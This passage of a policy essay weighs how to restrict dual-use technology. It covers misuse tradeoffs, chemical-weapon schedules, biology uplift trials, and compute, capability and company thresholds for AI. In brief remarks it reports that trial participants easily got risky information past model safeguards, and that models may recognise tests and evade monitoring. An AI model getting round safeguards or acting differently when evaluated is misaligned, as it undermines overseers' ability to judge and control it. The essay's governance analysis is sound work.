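2. The misuse reaches its victims by some route, for example when they open a fraudulent email.
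3. Other people respond, by punishing the culprit or changing the rules.

A government or company can intervene at any of these steps. At the first, a developer can turn away known scammers or remove pornography from the images it trains a model on. At the second, an email provider can filter out fraudulent messages. At the third, rules can give bystanders a reason to help. For example, American law lets cardholders dispute fraudulent charges above $50, so banks have an incentive to invest in security.

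Societies mostly rely on the later steps, because people know more by then. Someone who asks a chatbot how to break into a computer network may be a criminal or a security consultant testing a client's defences. The developer can't easily tell which, but the police can see what the person did with the answer. Almost any restriction at the first step therefore blocks some legitimate use, which Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. The losses can spread beyond the blocked users. If academics lose access to the most capable models, for instance, fewer people can find the models' faults.

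They express the tradeoff as two ratios:

Value Ratio = harm from misuse ÷ benefit from use

Targetedness Ratio = percentage cut in harm ÷ percentage cut in benefit

(They write the second fraction upside down at one point in their prose, but their formula uses this version.) Multiplying the two gives the harm a restriction prevents per unit of benefit it destroys. If the product is above 1, the restriction does more good than harm, before counting the cost of running it.

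Suppose a model brings benefits worth $1 billion a year and enables $20 million of fraud, so its Value Ratio is 0.02. A ban would eliminate both the benefits and the fraud, so its Targetedness Ratio is 1 and the product is 0.02. Society would give up $50 for every dollar of fraud it prevented. If the developer instead screens suspicious accounts, and this stops 60 percent of the fraud but deprives honest users of 0.5 percent of the benefits, the Targetedness Ratio is 120. The product is then 2.4, so the screening is worthwhile.

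The formula counts all misuse, including misuse that would have happened anyway. The harm in the Value Ratio should be only the harm that the technology adds. If half of the blocked fraudsters switch to another model and steal as much as before, the screening prevents half as much harm and the product falls to 1.2.

### Three conditions for restricting a capability

Few regulators could fill in these ratios with real figures, so Anderljung and Hazell also give three conditions that strengthen the case for restricting a capability:

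- **Later steps don't work well enough.** Nobody can reliably defend a city against a nuclear attack, so governments try to limit who can get the weapon.
- **The harm is large.** It may exceed the benefits, as with DeepNude, an app that produced fake nude pictures of real people. It may also be so large in absolute terms that a well-aimed restriction is worth a lot of money to design.
- **The restriction hardly affects legitimate use.** An invisible mark in AI-generated images, for example, helps platforms find fakes and costs honest users almost nothing.

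Fraudulent emails are a poor fit for the third condition. A scammer's message can look just like a marketing email, so a filter strict enough to stop scams would also stop many marketing emails. Anderljung and Hazell suggested logging suspicious requests and investigating the accounts that keep making them.

Anderljung and Hazell found a stronger case for restriction in drug discovery. In 2021 two researchers showed that a model for designing medicines could search for poisons instead, and within hours it had listed more than 40,000. Treating the victims of a chemical attack is hard and punishment comes too late, so the first two conditions hold. For the third, Anderljung and Hazell proposed offering such models only online, where the provider could block the most toxic results and approve exceptions for researchers working on antidotes.

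That would deter some people, but the researchers had built their model from public data and run it on a 2015 laptop, and a determined attacker could do the same. An attacker who has designed a poison still has to make it, and Anderljung and Hazell thought controls outside AI, such as requiring custom chemical manufacturers to screen orders, were probably more important.

### Poisons, purposes and quantities

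The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has to separate weapons from ordinary chemistry. Chlorine, for example, killed soldiers in the First World War and now disinfects drinking water. The treaty has to keep armies from using chlorine as a weapon without banning the chemical outright, because a complete ban would make people ill.

The negotiators solved this with the *general purpose criterion*. Under the treaty's second article, published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose. Permitted purposes are peaceful uses such as industry, farming, medicine and research; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that don't depend on poisoning people; and law enforcement. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* points out that prohibition is therefore the default.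 This also lets the treaty cover poisons nobody has invented yet.

Inspectors can't observe intentions, so the Chemical Weapons Convention also requires the type and quantity of a chemical to fit its stated purpose, which they can check. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls this rule the principle of consistency. A laboratory that tests gas masks may need a few grams of a nerve agent. If inspectors found several tonnes there, they could tell that the amount didn't fit that purpose without knowing what the director intended.

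The treaty also sorts the chemicals that most need monitoring into three schedules, weighing each chemical's danger against how much legitimate use it has. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Global Chemical Industry Compliance Programme for Implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006) reprints the criteria. The same site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives the limits for Schedule 1, and *Thresholds*, a page from India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC), gives the inspection thresholds for the other two.

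| Schedule | Legitimate use | Quantity rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or none | A country may hold at most 1 tonne in total, only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Most approved facilities may make up to 10 kg a year. Laboratories making less than 100 g a year for research or medicine need not declare it. |
| 2 | Some, but not in large commercial quantities | Sites must declare amounts above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical. Inspections begin at ten times those amounts. |
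| 3 | May include large-scale industry | Sites must declare production above 30 tonnes a year. Inspections begin at 200 tonnes. |

Only the Schedule 1 figures are caps. A factory may make thousands of tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical if it declares them and lets inspectors in. Phosgene is in Schedule 3 even though it killed more soldiers in the First World War than any other gas, because plastics manufacturers need it in bulk. The schedules thus reflect what would be lost by restricting a chemical as well as how deadly it is.

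Lists go out of date. Governments first amended the schedules in 2019, a year after attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent that was not on them. The attack was still illegal, because the general purpose criterion determines which chemicals are forbidden as weapons. OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Inspectors use them to decide where to look.

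A law on AI could copy this division, with a broad ban on harmful purposes and a shorter list of systems to inspect. The check on quantities would be harder to copy. Someone with tonnes of nerve agent can't plausibly claim to be testing gas masks, but quantity wouldn't distinguish a fraudster from a student if each runs a single copy of the same model.

### The video recorder test

American copyright law uses a much more permissive test for technology. In 1976 Universal and Disney sued Sony over its Betamax video recorder, which people used to copy films and programmes from television. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984) the Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five to four. Justice John Paul Stevens adapted a rule from patent law, under which a company may sell an ordinary product even if some buyers use it to infringe a patent. Sony was not liable for its customers' copying if the recorder was merely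 "capable of substantial noninfringing uses".

The video recorder easily passed the Court's test because most owners taped programmes to watch later, which the Court considered fair use. Some broadcasters also welcomed this, including Fred Rogers, who presented a children's programme and testified that recording helped families by letting them show it at a time that suited them.

The test protects inventions whose best uses nobody has found yet. It also suits copyright, where each infringement costs a studio a little money and the studio can still sue whoever did the copying. The studios' losses were not permanent, since they later made a lot of money selling films on video. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Court closed one gap by holding that a company that encourages its customers to infringe can be liable whatever other uses its product has.

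Whether a technology has substantial harmless uses is a poor general test for dangerous technology, because it doesn't account for how bad the worst use could be. Nerve agents would arguably pass, since laboratories need them to test antidotes.

Suppose people use a tool a million times a year for harmless purposes, each worth $50, and misuse it 1,000 times, each causing $500 of harm. The benefits are $50 million and the harm is $0.5 million, so Anderljung and Hazell's Value Ratio is 0.01 and the Court's leniency makes sense. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a single misuse causes a $100 billion disaster, the harm rises by an average of $100 million a year and the ratio rises to about 2. Roughly 99.9 percent of uses are still harmless, so a test based only on whether a tool has harmless uses would give the same result in both cases.

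Even then, a ban may not be the best response. In this example, a ban would prevent $100.5 million of harm and destroy $50 million of benefits, a net gain of $50.5 million. A licence that removed 90 percent of the harm and 10 percent of the benefits would produce a net gain of about $85 million.

In the Betamax case, the Court was deciding whether existing copyright law made a seller of video recorders liable. It did not intend its test to limit legislation, and it left Congress free to write new rules for the recorders. People who cite the case against AI laws are applying a test for copyright lawsuits to legislation, and the justices never applied that test to technologies that could cause mass casualties.

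### Trials with and without AI

Researchers can run trials like those used for drugs to test whether AI helps would-be attackers. They assign some people to work with AI and others to work without it, and compare the results. Most of this work concerns biology, where the feared harm is largest.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reviews early attempts to measure how much language models help would-be attackers. In a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, 15 teams planned a biological attack on paper, some using only the internet and others also using a mid-2023 chatbot. Experts found no significant difference between the two groups' plans. By 2025 the results had begun to change. In a small trial by the AI company Anthropic, people using its model Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as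 high as people without it, and the company put stricter safeguards on the model.

Two larger trials of models from 2025 gave results that seem to conflict. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on hard biology problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts who had the internet but no AI on three of the four problem sets where a comparison was possible. About 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting risky information from the models, despite the safeguards.

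*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) moved the test into a real laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked on five tasks representing the steps of building a virus. The virus they used is not known to cause disease, and nobody taught them the techniques. One group had the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off, and the other had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

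This is partly because knowing an answer differs from being able to carry out a procedure by hand. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any AI model, presumably because videos show the physical steps. The models also often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, and novices could not always recognize the errors.

However, the laboratory result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Hong and colleagues had expected about 40 percent of the AI group and 19 percent of the other group to finish. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Across all the tasks combined, the estimated success rate was 1.4 times as high with AI (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62).

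Given the trial's results, a very large uplift from those models is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is quite possible. In the ten-novice example, multiplying each novice's chance by 1.4 would add four deaths a year on average. Whether that is tolerable depends on how severe the attack is, which uplift trials don't measure.

### What newer models have changed

The study by Gupta and colleagues is larger and more recent. It tested an unreleased model with 527 participants, and most of the researchers worked at Amazon. Each participant wrote a plan for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Some had only a search engine, some had the model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model's help the next day. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which ones involved AI.

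Gupta and colleagues decided in advance to call uplift "material" if, on at least one measure, the improvement was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revised ones. No biology measure met this standard. Only the radiological plans did, and a repeat test found no material uplift in them after the company retrained the model and tightened its filters.

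The biology results also show why a model's ability is a poor measure of its uplift. In 19 percent of the biology cases, experts rated the model's teaching at least as good as that of an experienced instructor with a doctorate. Yet people who used the model did not write materially better plans than people with a search engine. The standard for a material improvement was strict, so a smaller improvement could have fallen short of it. The participants only wrote plans, so the grades depend on experts' guesses about what would work.

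The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a trial of its new model, Beam. Novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, on paper only, using either Beam or Kimi K3, an existing model that anyone can download. Reflection concluded that neither model gave material uplift, but acknowledged that the sample was small, that one participant's score was far from the rest, and that the difference between the models was not statistically significant. The trial had no group without AI, so it could compare the two models and judge whether the plans were any good, but it couldn't measure how much either model adds to what novices could do with the internet alone.

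Laboratory trials lag behind the technology. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, when newer models were already on sale. They warned against treating their results as a worst case, because models, tools and users' skill would all improve. Models have since become far more capable, so a null result from 2025 offers little reassurance about models of late 2026. Zhang and colleagues found that AI working alone often did better than novices with AI, which suggests that the novices were holding it back. Users' inexperience matters less as models do more of the work themselves.

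### Added to what?

Reflection's choice of comparison matters as much as the size of any trial, because uplift is a difference and depends on the starting point. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which deals with models that anyone can download, recommends comparing a new model with existing tools and other companies' models. Releasing a new model adds little risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and easy to get. The framework notes that most evaluations still lack a systematic comparison of this kind.

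The reasoning is sound for a single release but can go badly wrong over a series of them. Suppose ten companies release models one after another, and each model makes an attacker 1.1 times as likely to succeed as the previous one did. Each company can truthfully say that it raised the chance by only 10%, but together they have multiplied it by 1.1^10, or about 2.6. Comparing the tenth model with the world before AI would show the whole increase, but it would also attribute the other nine companies' contributions to the tenth.

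California's SB 53 uses sources outside AI as its baseline. Its definition of catastrophic risk, in the text published by AGORA, excludes information from a model if the public can already get it "in a substantially similar form" without using a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an amendment to the bill added this exemption. A model that recites a published textbook therefore creates no catastrophic risk under the law. But a developer can't excuse its model by pointing to a rival's chatbot that gives the same answer, which prevents the problem of the ten companies.

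The exemption tests for uplift but sets no numerical threshold. It applies only to information, so it would not cover a model that carried out a cyberattack itself. Its scope depends mostly on what "substantially similar form" means. If the facts an attacker needs are scattered across fifty scientific papers, a model might combine them into one plan and explain what to do when a step fails. A broad reading would exempt that output because the facts were already public, but a narrow reading would not, because nothing similar to the whole plan was.

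The narrow reading of the exemption fits the evidence better. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, novices without AI could search the whole public internet, yet they did far worse than those with AI. Much of the models' benefit presumably came from helping novices find, sort and understand information that was already public. If courts read the exemption broadly, they would exempt much of the uplift that these trials were designed to measure.

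## Measurable stand-ins for danger: enrichment, range, key length and computing power

If a rule uses a phrase such as "substantially similar form", a court has to decide afterwards whether a model was dangerous. Customs officers and inspectors need something they can check in advance, so many rules rely on proxies, such as the milliwatt limit on laser pointers and the tonnages in the chemical schedules. Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, note that technical measures appeal to regulators because they are easy to define and measure, but are often poor indicators of harm.

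An imperfect proxy catches some harmless products and misses some dangerous ones. Suppose 5 of 200 products are dangerous. A low threshold catches all 5, along with 35 harmless products. A higher threshold catches only 8 products in total but misses 2 of the dangerous ones. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and only a better proxy reduces both.

The right threshold depends on what the law requires for products above it. If manufacturers only have to file a report, catching every dangerous product is worth 35 needless reports. If the law bans everything above the threshold, society loses 35 useful products.

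### Uranium at 20 percent

About 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share to between 3 and 5 percent for most power reactors and to about 90 percent for weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, sets its main threshold at 20 percent and classes uranium at or above that level as usable in a bomb without further enrichment.

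The 20 percent enrichment line has a basis in physics. A bare sphere of weapons-grade uranium must weigh roughly 50 kg to sustain a chain reaction. At 20 percent enrichment, it must weigh roughly 800 kg, which is impractical for most weapons.

By the industry's usual measure of effort, enriching natural uranium to 20 percent takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach the weapons-grade level of 90 percent. In natural uranium, each atom of uranium-235 comes with about 138 atoms of uranium-238. At 20 percent it comes with 4, so the plant has already removed 134 of the 138.

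The IAEA also uses a measure called a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium it is 25 kg of uranium-235, the amount in 125 kg of uranium enriched to 20 percent or 28 kg enriched to 90 percent. The agency estimated that Iran held about 441 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent in June 2025, which contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

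The agency uses these numbers to decide how closely inspectors watch. It aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within about a month if the material is ready for a bomb, and within about a year if it would need more enrichment.

Some dangerous material falls below each line. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, less than one significant quantity. In 2024 the physicist Scott Kemp and four colleagues argued in *Science* that a tonne or less of uranium enriched to just under 20 percent could make a bomb. They were concerned about new small reactors designed to run on this fuel and suggested lowering the limit to 10 or 12 percent. The 20 percent line also restricted harmless users, since many research reactors once ran on highly enriched fuel. Engineers have converted dozens of these reactors to fuel just below the line, so the rule burdened their users less than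 it first seemed to.

### Missiles: 500 kilograms and 300 kilometres

In 1987 seven governments set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal export agreement that now has 35 members. Its strictest category covers rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, and members are supposed to refuse nearly all such exports. The founders took 500 kg as the weight of a crude first nuclear warhead and 300 km as the distance an attacker would need to cover in the compact regions where they feared nuclear war.

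A missile can usually fly farther with a lighter load, so the regime considers what a missile could do with less weight as well as the seller's stated figures. Even so, manufacturers build missiles just under the limits. Russia offers an export version of its Iskander missile with a stated range of 280 km and a payload of 480 kg. India and Russia for years gave their BrahMos cruise missile a stated range of 290 km. Biological or chemical warheads can weigh far less than 500 kg, so members widened the guidelines in 1993 to account for them.

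The same thresholds also cover machines that few people had in mind in 1987. Large surveillance drones exceed both, although they fly slowly and return to base. In 2020 the United States announced that it would treat drones with a top speed below 800 km/h more leniently. Satellite launchers are a harder case, because a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also deliver a warhead.

### Encryption: 40 bits, then 56

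An encryption key is a secret number, and a key of *n* bits has 2^n possible values. Anyone without the key can try every value in turn, so each extra bit doubles the work of breaking the code while adding almost no work for users.

In 1992 the US government agreed to let companies export mass-market software with encryption keys of up to 40 bits, or about 1.1 trillion possible values. Officials hoped that these keys were weak enough for American intelligence agencies to keep reading foreign messages, but strong enough for ordinary business.

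The 40-bit keys allowed in exported software were soon too weak. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a 40-bit key from the Netscape browser in eight days, mostly with idle workstations. In early 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student in California, broke another in three and a half hours. By then the government had raised the limit to 56 bits for companies that promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit key, but in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, broke one in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The government dropped the key-recovery condition at the end of that year, and in January 2000 it allowed companies to export mass-market encryption of any key length after a technical review.

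Key length was a good proxy for how hard a code was to break. But no limit on it could let intelligence agencies read messages and also keep those messages safe from criminals, because criminals could break the same keys a few years later. The limit also did not keep strong encryption from anyone who wanted it. A 1999 survey led by researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Banks, shops and their customers abroad used weaker protection than they could have had. Some of the weakness remained after the rule ended. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could force many websites and browsers back to the old export-grade keys.

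The nuclear and missile thresholds lasted longer than the limits on encryption key length, mostly because of what they measure. The critical mass of uranium is the same as it was in 1945, whereas the number of keys a computer can try per second has risen enormously. Enrichment plants and rocket factories are large, expensive and few, so the governments that host them can agree on a rule, but anyone could write or copy encryption software. Most civilian users of uranium could also stay below 20 percent enrichment without losing much, while nearly every user of encryption was better off with a longer key.

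Training a large AI model is partly like enriching uranium and partly like encryption. It takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies make and which need a great deal of electricity. But the methods that make training cheaper are ideas and code, and they spread as encryption did.

### Counting the operations

Engineers measure *training compute* in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

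C ≈ 6ND

*N* is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and *D* is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training text. For each token, the model performs two operations per parameter, multiplying by it and adding the result to a running total. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more.

Meta published both figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a model it released in 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

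6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, gives the same total. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, *N* counts only the parameters used. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24, less than a tenth of Llama's total.

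Many companies publish neither number. In those cases, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its test scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. It puts OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 operations, so with an average error the true figure could be above or below 10^26. Regulators can ask the companies directly, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that neither the European nor the American rules included an independent technical way to check the answers.

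### The European and American lines

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will, and can seek to have the model excluded by arguing that it poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate models that no provider has reported, and CSIS notes that these can include models below 10^25 FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains that the Commission can also change the threshold without a vote of the full Parliament.

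Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to back these powers with fines on providers of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

American lawmakers mostly use a threshold ten times as high, taken from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, a threshold Andrew Ng compared to regulating motors by horsepower. For the much smaller models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but bills in several states use its main threshold, usually with an added financial test. Quartz reported that in June 2026 Anthropic proposed a federal law with the lower European threshold and two alternative tests of the developer's size.

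| Rule or proposal | Computing power | Money |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP | None |
| Biden executive order (revoked) | More than 10^26 FLOP | None |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10^26 FLOP | At least $100 million of computing for the model |
| California SB 53; New York RAISE Act; Massachusetts bill | More than 10^26 FLOP | Developer's yearly revenue of about $500 million or more |
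| Michigan bill | None | More than $5 million of computing for the model, and more than $100 million by the developer in a year |
| Anthropic's proposal (2026) | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than $500 million of AI revenue, or more than $1 billion spent on AI research and development |

Llama 3.1 405B is well over the European threshold and a little over a third of the way to the American one. DeepSeek-V3 is below both, yet it was the basis for DeepSeek-R1, a cheap reasoning model released in January 2025. R1's release worried American legislators enough that an early version of New York's bill covered models made by *distillation*, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's answers. CSIS suggests that the drafters dropped this wording because naming one technique would have left out small, powerful models made in other ways.

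### How many models are over the lines

Nobody has a reliable current count of AI models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. In about mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 such models and another 22 that it could not rule out. CSIS, citing Epoch AI's data for May 2026, counted only about fifteen models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP and three above 10^26 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5). Epoch AI's earlier list also had Grok 3 above 10^26, but the only other model it placed there was Claude Opus 4, based on a speculative estimate.

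Forecasters had expected far more. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models over 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave a similar median of 24 by the end of 2026, and projected 165 models over the European threshold by the end of 2028.

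Secrecy explains part of the gap. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a *New York Times* figure of nearly 10^27 operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out after CSIS made its count. Efficiency seems to explain another part. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that set capability records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). That figure includes the later stages of training, according to a LessWrong discussion begun by backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026), though one reply pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more.

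California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A model trained with less can therefore be among the most capable in the world without meeting this definition.

### Why the proxy is getting worse

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere, foresaw this in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that governments had not justified the particular thresholds they chose. For example, she noted that Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, a much larger model released a year earlier, in 2023. By the 6ND formula, Llama 3 8B took about a fifth as much computing to train.

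Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language ability had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a level that takes 10^26 FLOP to reach today would take 10^25 in a little over two years. Meanwhile, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a doubling of frontier training compute about every six months, or a tenfold increase in 20 months. A fixed compute threshold therefore becomes less accurate over time, as growing training runs push more unremarkable models above it and efficiency gains let increasingly capable models stay below it.

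Distillation and other shortcuts add to the missed models. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites research by Pistillo and Villalobos, who identified four ways to get frontier capabilities below the threshold:

- fine-tuning a smaller existing model;
- reusing components of other models;
- expanding a model that already exists;
- spending unusually large amounts of computing when the model answers.

The formula does not count computing at the time of use. Producing one token takes about 2N operations, so a 1,000-token answer from Llama 3.1 405B uses about 8 × 10^14 FLOP, and an answer with 100,000 tokens of reasoning uses a hundred times as much. The longer reasoning may solve a problem that the short answer gets wrong, but the model's training compute is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP either way.

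### A filter or a ceiling

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler gave the standard defence of using computing power as a threshold in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accepted that compute is a crude measure of risk and proposed using it only to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Officials would then test those models and use the results to decide on precautions.

Compute has advantages for that purpose. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, points out that developers can estimate it before training a model and that data centre owners may be able to confirm it. Capability tests can't be run until the model exists, and by then someone could steal it. The burden is also small. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few companies can afford frontier training,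 and each does it only once or twice a year. The California report concluded that if legislators use compute at all, it may work best as an easy initial screen.

This is a good answer to the complaint that the line catches harmless models, because the closer look can clear them. It does less about dangerous models below the line, since nobody examines them. The EU's power to designate smaller models partly fixes that, but SB 53 has no equivalent. According to CSIS, the bill's drafters considered and dropped a weaker version, in which the attorney general would have reported the danger from smaller developers to the legislature and waited for a new law.

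The filter defence also doesn't apply to proposals that would forbid training above a certain amount of compute. Such a ceiling needs a much better proxy than a filter does, because no later review would correct its mistakes. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which name an absolute ceiling, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a factor of a thousand. Two of the four would have outlawed Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone has been able to download since 2024. The other two would have allowed a model trained with 26 times as much compute.

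*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a training limit works only if advanced models need large clusters of chips that governments can monitor, and if models trained below the limit are not dangerous. Training spread over many small sites would undermine the monitoring. Governments could respond by capping the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a skilled developer might evade that. Better algorithms undermine the assumption that models trained below the limit are not dangerous, and Anthropic's disclosure suggests that this is already happening. backslashN called it bad news for most of the proposed international agreements.

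### Measuring the model instead

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist suggested replacing compute with perplexity, a measure of what training achieved (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, and a lower value means better predictions. Companies would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

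Perplexity reflects efficiency gains that an operation count does not. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the log perplexity of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. But Radar Digital notes that measures of the models' abilities had not sped up to match.

Perplexity is hard to compare between companies because their models split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models each give the correct next word a probability of 1 in 8. If the word is one token, the perplexity is 8. If it is three tokens, their average probability is 1 in 2 and the perplexity is 2, although both models predicted the word equally well. Companies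 could avoid this problem by measuring per character and agreeing on a common test text.

A deeper problem is that perplexity does not reflect what happens after pretraining, including *reinforcement learning*, the next stage, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Kaplan (2026) makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to the proposal. In his figures, as reported by Radar Digital, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 only 137, even though GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining result. Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining alone could push companies into more reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment risks. He preferred to combine tests of a model's final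 abilities, its capacity to evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building new AI.

### Capability thresholds

Tests of what a finished model can do indicate its danger more directly than any measure of its training. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have frameworks in which certain capabilities trigger stronger security and limits on release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes these frameworks and objects that they specify a developer's duties but include little about who may use the capability afterwards.

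The strongest recent evidence for capability thresholds comes from Anthropic's model Mythos. In April 2026 the company restricted its release after the model reportedly found thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems by itself. CSIS records that this led the White House to consider reviewing the most capable models before release, which it had not done before under President Trump. The capability that alarmed officials would not have shown up in an operation count.

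But capability is much harder to measure than compute. Wang and Barocas argue that test questions often bear little resemblance to real tasks, and that fine-tuning or a different prompt can change how the same model behaves. A developer who tests carelessly may also miss an ability that a determined user later brings out. Models may also recognise when they are being tested, which would make the tests much less useful. Pachocki expects this awareness to increase as perplexity falls, along with a further decline in the methods that companies now use to check their models' alignment.

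### Thresholds by company

The other alternative is to regulate developers by size and cover everything they build. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment. A company's finances are more stable than its training methods, and the rules would apply whichever technique it used. They would also cover models it uses only internally.

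*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* described generic thresholds of this kind as undesirable under the conditions of June 2025. A company's size doesn't determine whether what it builds is dangerous. SB 53 makes the problem of small developers worse because its main duties apply only to companies that meet both its computing-power and revenue tests. A start-up that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP but earned only $20 million would escape those duties, even though low revenue wouldn't make its model any safer.

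Anthropic's December disclosure still strengthens the case for company thresholds. If leading developers can reach the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP, a test based on company size will identify them more reliably than that compute threshold. Spending is probably a better test than revenue. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without a product. A revenue test would miss such a company until it had customers, while a threshold for research spending could catch it during development. Neither test would catch a small team that cheaply distilled another company's model.

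## How biology drew its line and ran its pauses

Biologists can't gauge how dangerous an experiment is with a number like an operation count. Almost any discovery about how a microbe causes disease could help someone spread it, and most also help doctors fight it. US advisers responded by singling out a small class of research for extra review and called it *dual use research of concern*. Scientists and the US government have also paused whole kinds of experiment, most notably in 1974, 2014 and 2025. People who want a pause in AI development sometimes cite the 1974 pause as a model.

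### Which research is "of concern"

A few years after the anthrax letters of 2001, a committee of the US National Academies looked for ways to hinder bioterrorists without impeding biological research. Its work led to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research* quotes the board's 2004 charter, which defined dual-use research as legitimate biological research that someone may misuse against public health or national security. That definition covers most of microbiology, so it was too broad to use for choosing which projects to review.

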